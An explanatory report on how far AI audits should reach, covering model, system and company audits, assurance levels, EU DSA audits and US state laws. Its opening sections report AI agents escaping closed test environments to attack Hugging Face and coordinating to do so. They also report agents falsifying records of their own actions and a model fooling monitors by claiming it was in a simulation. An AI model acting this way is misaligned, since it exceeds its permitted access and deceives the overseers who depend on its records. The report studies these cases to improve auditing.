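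An auditor can find an open connection by trying to use it. To find out what a system could reach from a closed environment, she needs to test that environment with a model at least as capable as the system, since a weaker model's failure to get out is little evidence that the system would fail too. She may also need many agents. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work separately, about one will get out on average, but if they share what they find, there is about a 70% chance that all 1,200 can. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents achieved things together that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

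### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the model responsible, paused some training, and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, it now requires that software monitor their written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools. For its more capable Astra class, the rule covers every use with tools. This resembles the 2023 framework in that the amount of scrutiny depends on both capability and access. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule should change the response to an alert like the one in June.

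Anthropic stopped its security tests and restarted them under new rules, which it has also asked outside testers to accept. Before every evaluation, testers must check that the environment is closed and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They must also monitor each run as it happens and confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports this last requirement. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack.

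These measures adopt the part of Sharkey and colleagues' proposal on checking access, but the companies mostly check themselves. METR's work at both companies began after the harm, whereas the framework calls for an audit before a system gets new access.

Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Agents at OpenAI had falsified small parts of the records of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. An auditor should therefore compare what a model wrote with network records that the model cannot alter.

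### Putting test environments and internal use in scope

The scope of an audit of a developer of capable agents should list every environment where a model runs with tools, including training, safety tests, staff use and outside testers' premises. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, and later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A list organised by product would also miss evaluations, because no product was running in them.

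For each environment, the auditor should record what the model may do, test what it can connect to, and look for effects outside the environment. Someone has to repeat the connection test after each model update and whenever the environment changes because, according to the technical report on the Hugging Face breach, several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap. The auditor should also follow some past alerts from the first warning to the final decision, which extends the audit from the model to the company's management.

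An auditor cannot list everyone an agent might affect if it got out, since that could include any organisation with a computer online. It is more practical to examine the boundary closely and then search outgoing traffic records for signs that something has crossed it. Reports from outsiders are useful when they exist. Hugging Face's findings helped OpenAI confirm that the two companies were investigating the same attack. But the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so an absence of complaints is little evidence that a boundary has held.

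## Should the audit cover the model, the system or the whole company?

An audit that follows an alert through to management's decision goes well beyond the model, and researchers disagree about whether audits should normally go that far. Some would focus on the model, because thousands of products share it. Others would examine the finished product, the developer's whole organisation, or the places where people are harmed. The choice affects which faults an audit can find and how many audits anyone can afford.

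### What a model audit does best

If 2,000 clinics use one model and an auditor finds that it confuses two drugs with similar names, the developer can correct the fault once for all of them. Auditors who examined each clinic's product separately would have to find the same fault each time, and might mistake it for a local problem. A model audit is also easy to repeat, since the auditor can ask every new version the same questions and compare the answers.

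*Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) places the model audit after initial training and before anyone adapts the model for a particular product. Because the auditor can't test every future use, Mökander and colleagues propose examining characteristics that are relevant to social or ethical risks, carry over predictably into products, and can be measured. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data from the model. One test they suggest is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including healthcare, but they caution that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field such as drug dosing.

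Some harms are hard to detect by auditing the model alone. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the country and the decision being made, so Mökander and colleagues leave it mainly to audits of products. An auditor also can't tell from a model's answers whether thieves could copy its weights, because that depends on the security of the computers that store them.

### Two meanings of a system audit

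People use "system audit" for two different jobs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system-level audit of the controls around a developer's models. The auditor checks who can access an unreleased model, whether the logs record the right activity, and whether alerts reach someone who can act on them. She checks these controls in live operation, where one that looked sound on paper may fail.

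The "application audit" that Mökander and colleagues describe examines a product built on the model, often by another company. The auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model's developer intended, then assesses how its outputs affect people. If the developer's terms rule out approving prescriptions, the more powerful version of the clinics' chatbot would fail before the auditor tested its outputs.

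An auditor needs to test the model as well as the company's controls, because an audit of the controls alone can't show how much danger they have to contain. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches 95% of the times someone gets round a model's safeguards. It will miss one case a month if this happens 20 times, but 1,000 if it happens 20,000 times.

### Three layers that feed one another

Mökander and colleagues combine model and application audits with a third kind, the governance audit, which examines how the developer makes decisions, documents its work and assigns responsibility. They would make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of large language models, and use application audits more selectively. Governance auditors need the most access, including to staff and internal documents. Application auditors often need only the product itself and public information.

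The auditors at each layer are meant to share their findings. Suppose the model auditor reports that the clinics' model gives worse advice about doses when a patient's record is long. The application auditor then checks whether the chatbot's design accounts for this weakness. If the chatbot's logs later contain dangerous answers, the developer should use them to improve the model. The governance auditor checks that somebody at the developer reads reports of such answers. Different firms could do the three audits, since each takes different skills.

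Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for the companies that build products on a model, but left them out because so many scattered firms would be hard to audit. An application auditor would therefore test the clinics' chatbot, but nobody would examine how the integrator decided to let a program trim patients' records or who approved it. Mökander and colleagues also describe their chosen activities as jointly sufficient to identify the risks of language models, but these activities are a blueprint, and they report no trial of it on a real developer.

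### Four ways to misjudge a company

Brundage and colleagues make the developer's whole organisation the main unit of an audit because of the danger of abstraction errors. They describe four forms of these errors.

They call one form portfolio blindness. A developer has many models, including research models, partner previews and customer-specific versions, and an auditor may see only the most visible or best behaved. The attack on Hugging Face, six months after their paper, fits this description, since even an accurate audit of ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

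Configuration drift occurs when the company runs a different set-up from the one the auditor tested. Instructions, filters, tools and the rules for choosing which model answers can all change while the main model stays the same. Suppose the clinics' integrator starts sending night-time questions to a cheaper model. An auditor who tested the chatbot only by day would have no evidence about the quality of perhaps 30,000 of its 100,000 daily answers.

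Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may help someone who spreads the request over several chats, or may carry it out as an agent through a long series of harmless-looking steps. At the clinics, the designers of the trimming program might have it drop old prescriptions because they expect the chatbot to ask patients what they take. The chatbot's designers might leave out that question because they expect the record to be complete, and both programs would still pass their own tests.

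Finally, an auditor may check the security of the product but not of the storage that holds the model's weights. A company can protect its product well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, and still protect that storage poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

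They insist that these errors are not rare, but they give examples rather than count how often past assessments made them. The list is still useful because each error suggests a check. The auditor can ask for an inventory of every model, compare the tested set-up with the live one, test the assembled system, and look for the least secure place where the company keeps anything valuable.

### Models, hardware and governance

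To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to look at a company through three "lenses". The first covers models and systems, including filters, standing instructions and user authentication. The second covers how much computing hardware the company has, what it uses the hardware for, and how well it protects it. The third covers governance, including the company's safety culture as well as its formal rules.

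A safety auditor can find activity that nobody mentioned by counting a developer's hardware. Suppose a developer has 100,000 specialised chips, and its records of training, testing and customer use account for 80,000 of them in a given month. The other 20,000 may have been idle or broken, or they may have been training a model that is missing from the inventory. Even a harmless gap would show that the company doesn't fully know what its computers are doing.

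The governance lens helps the auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. A safety report is less trustworthy if its writer's bonus depended on the release date, and staff interviews may reveal that people skip a check that the written procedure requires. In the Hugging Face case, tests of the model could have shown that it was able to exploit security flaws, and an account of what was running on OpenAI's research computers could have led an auditor to the security test. Only the governance lens would have covered the alert that staff dismissed in June.

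One audit doesn't have to cover all of this. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of a single area, provided that the audits together cover the company and each report lists the assumptions under which its findings represent the whole.

### How scope widens with the level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels. The cost and readiness estimates in this table are theirs, from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

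| Level | What the auditor examines | Time and access | What can still escape her | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Months; some view of the models' inner workings, staff interviews, decision records | Problems in areas she didn't sample; lasting concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
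| 3, high | Potentially everything the company does | Several years; full access to models and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Everything, including whether hardware and records are genuine | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

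With more evidence, an auditor can draw broader conclusions. At level 1, she might report that in three weeks she found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she might confirm that the company followed its own release rules for that system. At level 3, she could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size. Level 4 adds little to the scope. It mainly removes the need to trust the company, which is why Brundage and colleagues think it could one day support agreements between rival governments.

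Only level 1 was feasible when they wrote. They recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

Even level 1 is modest in practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first audits at that level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Gomez and colleagues say the review relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, with little direct inspection of the sensitive evidence behind them.

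The scale also combines how much of the company the auditor examines with how thoroughly she examines it, though the two can vary separately. A team with full access to a single medical model for a year could learn almost everything about it, and their finding would justify great confidence in claims about that model but very little in claims about the company. A report therefore needs to state both the level and what was audited. Otherwise readers could mistake confidence in the model for confidence in the company, which is the error the levels should prevent.

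### Auditors inside the company

Few outsiders can get the access that the higher levels require, but a company's own auditors may have it already. Banks and listed companies commonly have an internal audit function, whose staff check how the company manages risk and report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues examined how a frontier AI developer could set one up. They compare audits of models, of the surrounding systems, of governance, and of all three together:

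| Audit | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Quickly | High | High |
| System | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | Slowly | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for combined audits seems generous, because a combined audit's findings about the model will go out of date as quickly as any other audit's. Gomez and colleagues reason that if one layer weakens, controls in the others can reveal the problem or make up for it.

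Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on governance audits alone, though the table could lead a board to choose them because they are cheap, durable and easy on the engineers. They give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that attackers breached in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and had incident-handling policies, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which the attackers then used. An auditor who only read the policies and interviewed the managers might have been satisfied, but also checking a sample of servers could have revealed the missing patches.

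Audit frequency also affects how much an internal audit can cover. Gomez and colleagues put the usual gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so roughly three releases would pass between annual audits. They consider an annual cycle suitable for governance and stable controls, but would audit models and fast-changing systems more often where the stakes justify it. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases, so a company could hardly review every part of its business this way.

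Outsiders may still see an internal audit as the company assessing itself. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material within the company. This arrangement would also suit an external auditor. The internal team could maintain the inventory of models, computers and test environments, and the external auditor could check it for omissions and choose for herself which items to examine.

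### Harm beyond the developer

Brundage and colleagues propose a broad audit, but it leaves out companies that only integrate or deploy models. They argue that auditing a model benefits every product built on it and that, in practice, nobody could fully trust an audit of a downstream company unless an auditor had also examined the underlying model. They also concentrate on models whose weights the developer keeps private, and say that only part of the framework applies to models with published weights.

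Their own reasoning supports extending the audit beyond the company. If safe components can form an unsafe system inside one company, they can also do so across two. The integrator's program trimmed the record, and the trimmed record misled the clinics' chatbot. An auditor with complete access to the developer could have examined every model, chip and meeting note and found nothing wrong, because the developer was only one part of the system that served the patient.

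An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University goes much further. It separates hazards, which might cause harm in future, from harms that people suffer, and argues that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce the harm. Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, and the US responded to the failure of the levees by building a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But the essay attributes the harm to weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure as well as to the storm and the levees. It calls for assessors to start with a harm and work backwards through the people, organisations and technology that together produce it.

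The essay's main example is creating and sharing sexual images of people without their consent. The developer of an image model can block some requests. Dataset makers can remove such images before anyone trains on them, payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell them, and websites can take them down when a victim complains. An audit of the model, or even of its developer, would examine only a fraction of these defences. The essay therefore recommends assessing each use case. Deployers would assess the risks of their own uses, with help from outsiders who know the harm well, such as organisations that work with victims.

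The essay accepts that model evaluations are necessary but objects to treating them as sufficient. However, someone who followed its approach, starting from known harms and asking deployers about their uses, would have had little reason to look at an unreleased model in a security test. The example of Hurricane Katrina also supports both sides, because better public services would not have held back the water, and somebody still had to inspect the levees.

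Putting the work on deployers would also be expensive. If a study of one clinic costs $20,000, studying all 2,000 would cost $40 million. A level 1 audit of the developer, at the top of the estimated range, would cost $300 per clinic. The essay notes that many deployers are small businesses or public bodies, and suggests that they share some of the infrastructure for managing risk.

Brundage and colleagues also call for layers, with assessments of particular sectors and high-risk deployments alongside the audit of the developer. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which layer deserves the most money and attention. For the clinics, a sensible division would be one audit of the developer whose results every customer can use, one audit of the integrator, and studies of a dozen clinics, which would cost $240,000 at the same $20,000 each. The integrator is the easiest to overlook, because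 Mökander and colleagues leave out its management and Brundage and colleagues leave it out entirely.

European rules already address two of these layers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the EU's code of practice asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. It also says the AI Act requires an external assessment before companies sell AI for high-risk uses such as lending or medical care. The Knight essay describes this second duty more narrowly. It says providers mostly assess themselves, and outside evaluation is reserved for AI that is a product or a product's safety component. If so, high-risk uses, the layer closest to the people affected, often have no independent auditor.

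### Do wider audits find more?

There is good evidence that outsiders find problems developers have missed. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by government institutes in the UK and the US that identified safety issues, which developers fixed before release. But the institutes tested AI systems, not whole companies, so their success is stronger evidence for making audits independent than for making them broad. Third-party assessors still concentrate on models and seldom examine a company's safety culture or the controls on its platform, so there are hardly any broad audits to compare with narrow ones.

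*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to comparing the layers. It describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST examined them by testing the model, having people try to make it misbehave, and observing ordinary use, which NIST calls field testing. The three scenarios were called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

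NIST had expected field testing to help show what content people encountered, how often interactions did good or harm, and to whom. In its conclusion, NIST (2025) reports that results from all three methods can be combined in a single structured measurement, but does not claim that field testing found faults the other two had missed. The pilot therefore shows that auditors can combine layers, at least for small applications. It assessed only the applications, not the organisations behind them.

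The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence for auditing more of a company, because they happened outside any public product. They show what a narrow audit can miss, but not that a wider one would have caught it. Even Anthropic, with unrestricted access to its own records, overlooked one incident at first.

Financial auditors have long examined whole companies, and their failures are a reason for caution about relying on a broad scope. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as failures of auditing. They also warn of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. A broad scope is of little use if that dependence keeps an auditor from reporting what she finds.

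The proposals also come from people with an interest in the answer. Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a kind of think tank that doesn't aim to become the auditor itself, though it planned pilot audits.

Pilots like these could test whether broader audits are worth their cost. Two independent teams could audit the same developer with the same budget, one focusing on its leading product and the other spreading its work across the company. A third group could then judge how serious each team's findings were, without knowing which team made them. The equal budgets matter because a level 2 audit costs at least twice as much as most level 1 audits, and a team with twice the money would probably find more problems whatever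 its scope.

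## What measures of reach do laws use?

Legislators who want compulsory audits have to decide which companies to audit and what the auditors must examine, but they often treat these as one decision. A threshold such as 45 million users determines only which companies are audited, so the audit may still leave out most of what a company's system does.

### Five laws compared

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, measures reach by number of users. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, and uses reach as a secondary test. Laws in three US states combine computing power with revenue.

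| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | What the assessment must cover | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Assess risks; hire an independent auditor every year | Compliance with the Act, including its rules on systemic risks | First audit reports in late 2024 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the European Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | Systemic risks from the model | August 2025, with a year to comply |
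| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and reports | Catastrophic risks; no compulsory audit | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Similar to California's; no compulsory audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Audits from January 2028 |

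Only the DSA and the Illinois law require a yearly independent audit. The DSA has produced three rounds of reports, so it offers the best evidence of what happens when a user count triggers an audit.

### "Reach" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act includes "reach" in its definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65). The risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on one another's products. Wide reach can therefore satisfy the market-effect condition without evidence of harm, but the risk must still come from high-impact capabilities.

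Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), it can do this even for models below the compute threshold.

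Annex XIII lists the criteria for such a decision, including the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered end-users. Another criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market "due to its reach". The Act presumes this impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

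Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk category, because it satisfies only one criterion and *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment of them all. The Act gives no figure for end-users, so a developer can't tell how many consumers would be enough.

The business-user test measures nominal reach, because it counts the businesses that can use a model, regardless of what they do with it. Suppose one developer has 10,000 small design studios as customers, and another has 9,000 customers, including integrators that supply software to 200,000 hospitals and banks. On a plain reading, the presumption applies only to the first developer.

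Tools and autonomy are better indicators of effective reach than user numbers, since they affect what a model can change. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that either factor can be decisive in deciding whether to designate the underlying model. A model with a few hundred users could therefore be designated if it can act on many other systems.

Once a model is in the category, its developer must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A voluntary code of practice adds that developers should keep monitoring their models after release and, as Fortune reported, give external evaluators free access, which is valuable but falls short of an audit.

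### Forty-five million users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" when it reaches an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the systemic risks of its service and hire an independent auditor every year. If the service stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission can withdraw the designation.

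The threshold is precise, but the law doesn't prescribe how to count users. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over Stripchat, a pornography site. Its owner, Technius, removed duplicate visits from the same person on several devices, which left about 62 million users. It then subtracted another 49% for visitors who had looked at one page and left, which reduced the total to about 31 million. The Commission replied that the figure for unique visitors already excluded such people.

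Technius later revised its count for the same period to about 37 million, which would have kept Stripchat below the threshold. Whether the site needed a yearly audit had therefore depended on a single assumption about brief visits. In October 2026 the EU's General Court still upheld the designation, because the Commission could rely on the figures it had at the time. The court also held that the law is not unlawfully vague for leaving the counting method open. Technius could still appeal on points of law.

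### How the auditors drew their scope

A DSA audit covers the company's compliance with legal duties such as explaining content decisions, handling complaints, protecting minors and assessing systemic risks. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the auditor must give "reasonable assurance" about the whole audited period, not just one day. This scope is broad as written, but the first auditors narrowed it in several ways.

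Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG reports that 17 of the 19 used ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and argues that the standard's methods, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, suit systems that change slowly. If a check on an approval form works today, it will probably work tomorrow, but a video recommender responds differently to each user.

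The largest gaps appeared where the Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on minors and systemic risk. KPMG gave no conclusion on six provisions for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might hold important contrary evidence that EY had not seen.

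That is a reason to be cautious about a final verdict, but a weak reason to say nothing. An auditor could report what she found and add that the Commission may know more. FTI Consulting, which audited X, did give conclusions on duties under investigation. Holznagel finds no provision in the DSA that allows auditors to skip these duties, and points out that an audit would be most useful for them.

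Auditors also let companies define the standard. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but it doesn't define "frequently". Facebook's definition began at seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block. EY, the auditor, agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

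The auditors examined systemic risk even more narrowly. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, written for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a response. An auditor who took this approach to the clinics' chatbot would confirm that someone had rated the risk of an overdose, but would not check whether the rating was right.

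EY's report on YouTube went further and gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. These systems choose what users see, so the auditor had excluded the main way the service affects people. A reader who knew only that YouTube had passed the threshold and been audited could easily assume that the audit covered them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in other reports.

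Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test behaviour directly, using accounts that imitate real users. To check a ban on targeting advertisements at children, for example, an auditor could create accounts for a 14-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same interests, then compare the advertisements each receives. They cite earlier research which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of videos shown to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who read TikTok's description of its system would not have discovered this.

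Simulated accounts have problems too. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that small choices, such as session length, can change the result. An auditor would need to publish those choices and repeat the test with different ones.

### What three rounds of audits found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
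|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors gave most services a negative overall opinion, even though they found that the services complied with most individual duties. Services often failed to tell people promptly what had been decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of reports included a negative opinion on that duty.

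KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, calls the change a steady improvement. Some of it probably is, since several platforms fixed faults that auditors had identified. But the three percentages for individual duties add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out cases where the auditor gave no conclusion. For example, an auditor might approve 90 duties and reject ten. If the Commission then opened investigations into those ten and the next auditor declined to judge them, the published share of negative opinions would fall from 10% to zero without any change to the service.

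Something similar happened at X. In the first round, only FTI gave negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks, and X did not produce one assessment that it said existed. According to Albert, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative opinion on any individual duty in X's second report, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

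Companies may have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules on other audits require them to. The danger is that a company will choose a firm it expects to examine less. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop AI developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and want auditors to set their own criteria. The first DSA audits show why both proposals matter.

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audit reports on the first 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices, one of the more routine parts of the audits.

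The scope has since widened. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the third round of audits was due to add a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. The code applies only to companies that sign it, so two services with the same number of users can have audits of different scope. Even signing a code doesn't guarantee that the audit report will cover it, as only five of the seven platforms that had signed an earlier code on hate speech included the results in their 2025 reports.

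Companies had published many of the third-round reports by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that child safety dominates them. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. It rejected the site's argument that age checks would push people towards less safe alternatives. An auditor can therefore challenge a company's judgement as well as its paperwork.

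The companies' own assessments now treat generative AI as part of many risks. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as something people make elsewhere and bring to the platform. The Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had produced such images. A company that describes a risk as coming from outside can appear to cover the subject while leaving its own product largely out of the assessment.

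### Which part of ChatGPT did the Commission designate?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with this status (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties that come with the designation apply by January 2027, so ChatGPT's first yearly audit under them is still to come.

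OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The figure counts only people who use search. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and commentators disagree about whether the new duties cover them.

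Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine covers its information retrieval but not its chat function. Stan adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The DSA also requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which might include the ordinary chat function.

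The Commission has left room for the wider reading. It calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, will be able to investigate the functions behind it and related systems "where applicable". OpenAI must assess risks that include effects on minors and on mental well-being.

This choice of boundary could decide whether the audit covers some of ChatGPT's most serious risks. A teenager could talk to ChatGPT about suicide for three hours without triggering a web search. An auditor who examines only search might check the quality of the links ChatGPT gives about depression and miss that conversation. Although the law is not yet settled, the wider reading makes more sense for safety because the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first.

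Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the designation to let approved researchers request data from OpenAI for studies of systemic risk. They also expect it to require OpenAI to include its advertising system in its risk assessment. OpenAI's separate duties under the AI Act will continue, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of rules do not fit together neatly.

### Compute and revenue in three US states

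California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to "large frontier developers". SB 53 defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as generally following the California and New York rules, apart from the audit.

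The compute test can cover a company before it has any users. This is useful because unreleased models can cause harm, as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face did. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Developers may get more capability from the same amount of compute next year, and training compute doesn't show what a finished model can connect to. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford the work, but it is an even weaker guide to risk.

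Illinois will require independent audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. California and New York don't require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois requirement to the DSA's audits, because companies will have to show that their safety processes work as intended.

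Law firms describe the scope of that audit differently. Skadden writes that the auditor will check whether the company complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of "model risks and mitigations", which sounds much more like testing the AI itself.

Under the narrower, better-supported reading, the audit covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with that section, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini also connect the audit to the framework requirements. The auditor must report whether the developer complied, and the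 developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

An audit of compliance with a framework depends heavily on what the framework contains. If a developer promises to test each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release, the auditor can check that the tests happened and that managers acted on the results. But if the framework doesn't mention whether test environments are connected to the internet, the developer might pass even though its agents had been online for weeks. Facebook's auditor had a similar problem when it used Meta's own definition of "frequently".

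The law also limits which harms count. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes an exclusion for harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute". If criminals broke into a power company with a program whose menus a model had translated into English, the exclusion would probably apply. It would not apply if the model had found the security flaw. Many cases will fall between these two, and an auditor can't decide them without examining how the model and the other software worked together.

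Like the DSA, the Illinois law requires an independent auditor with technical expertise, in this case in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The DSA requires companies to publish the audit report, though they may redact sensitive details, while Illinois requires them to publish a high-level summary within 30 days. Under both laws the company chooses its auditor, so a dissatisfied developer in Illinois might be able to switch auditors, as X did.

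### Testing the triggers on three developers

Three invented companies show how differently these tests work. Finch runs a companion chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, 20 million of whom use its web search. It trained a small model with 10²⁴ operations and earns $200 million a year. Granite trained a very capable model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $2 billion a year and sells access to only 200 companies. Harbour earns $50 million a year. It trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, published the weights and doesn't know how many people use it.

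This comparison applies California's figures to all three states:

| Trigger | Finch: many users, weak model | Granite: few users, strong model | Harbour: open weights, no user count |
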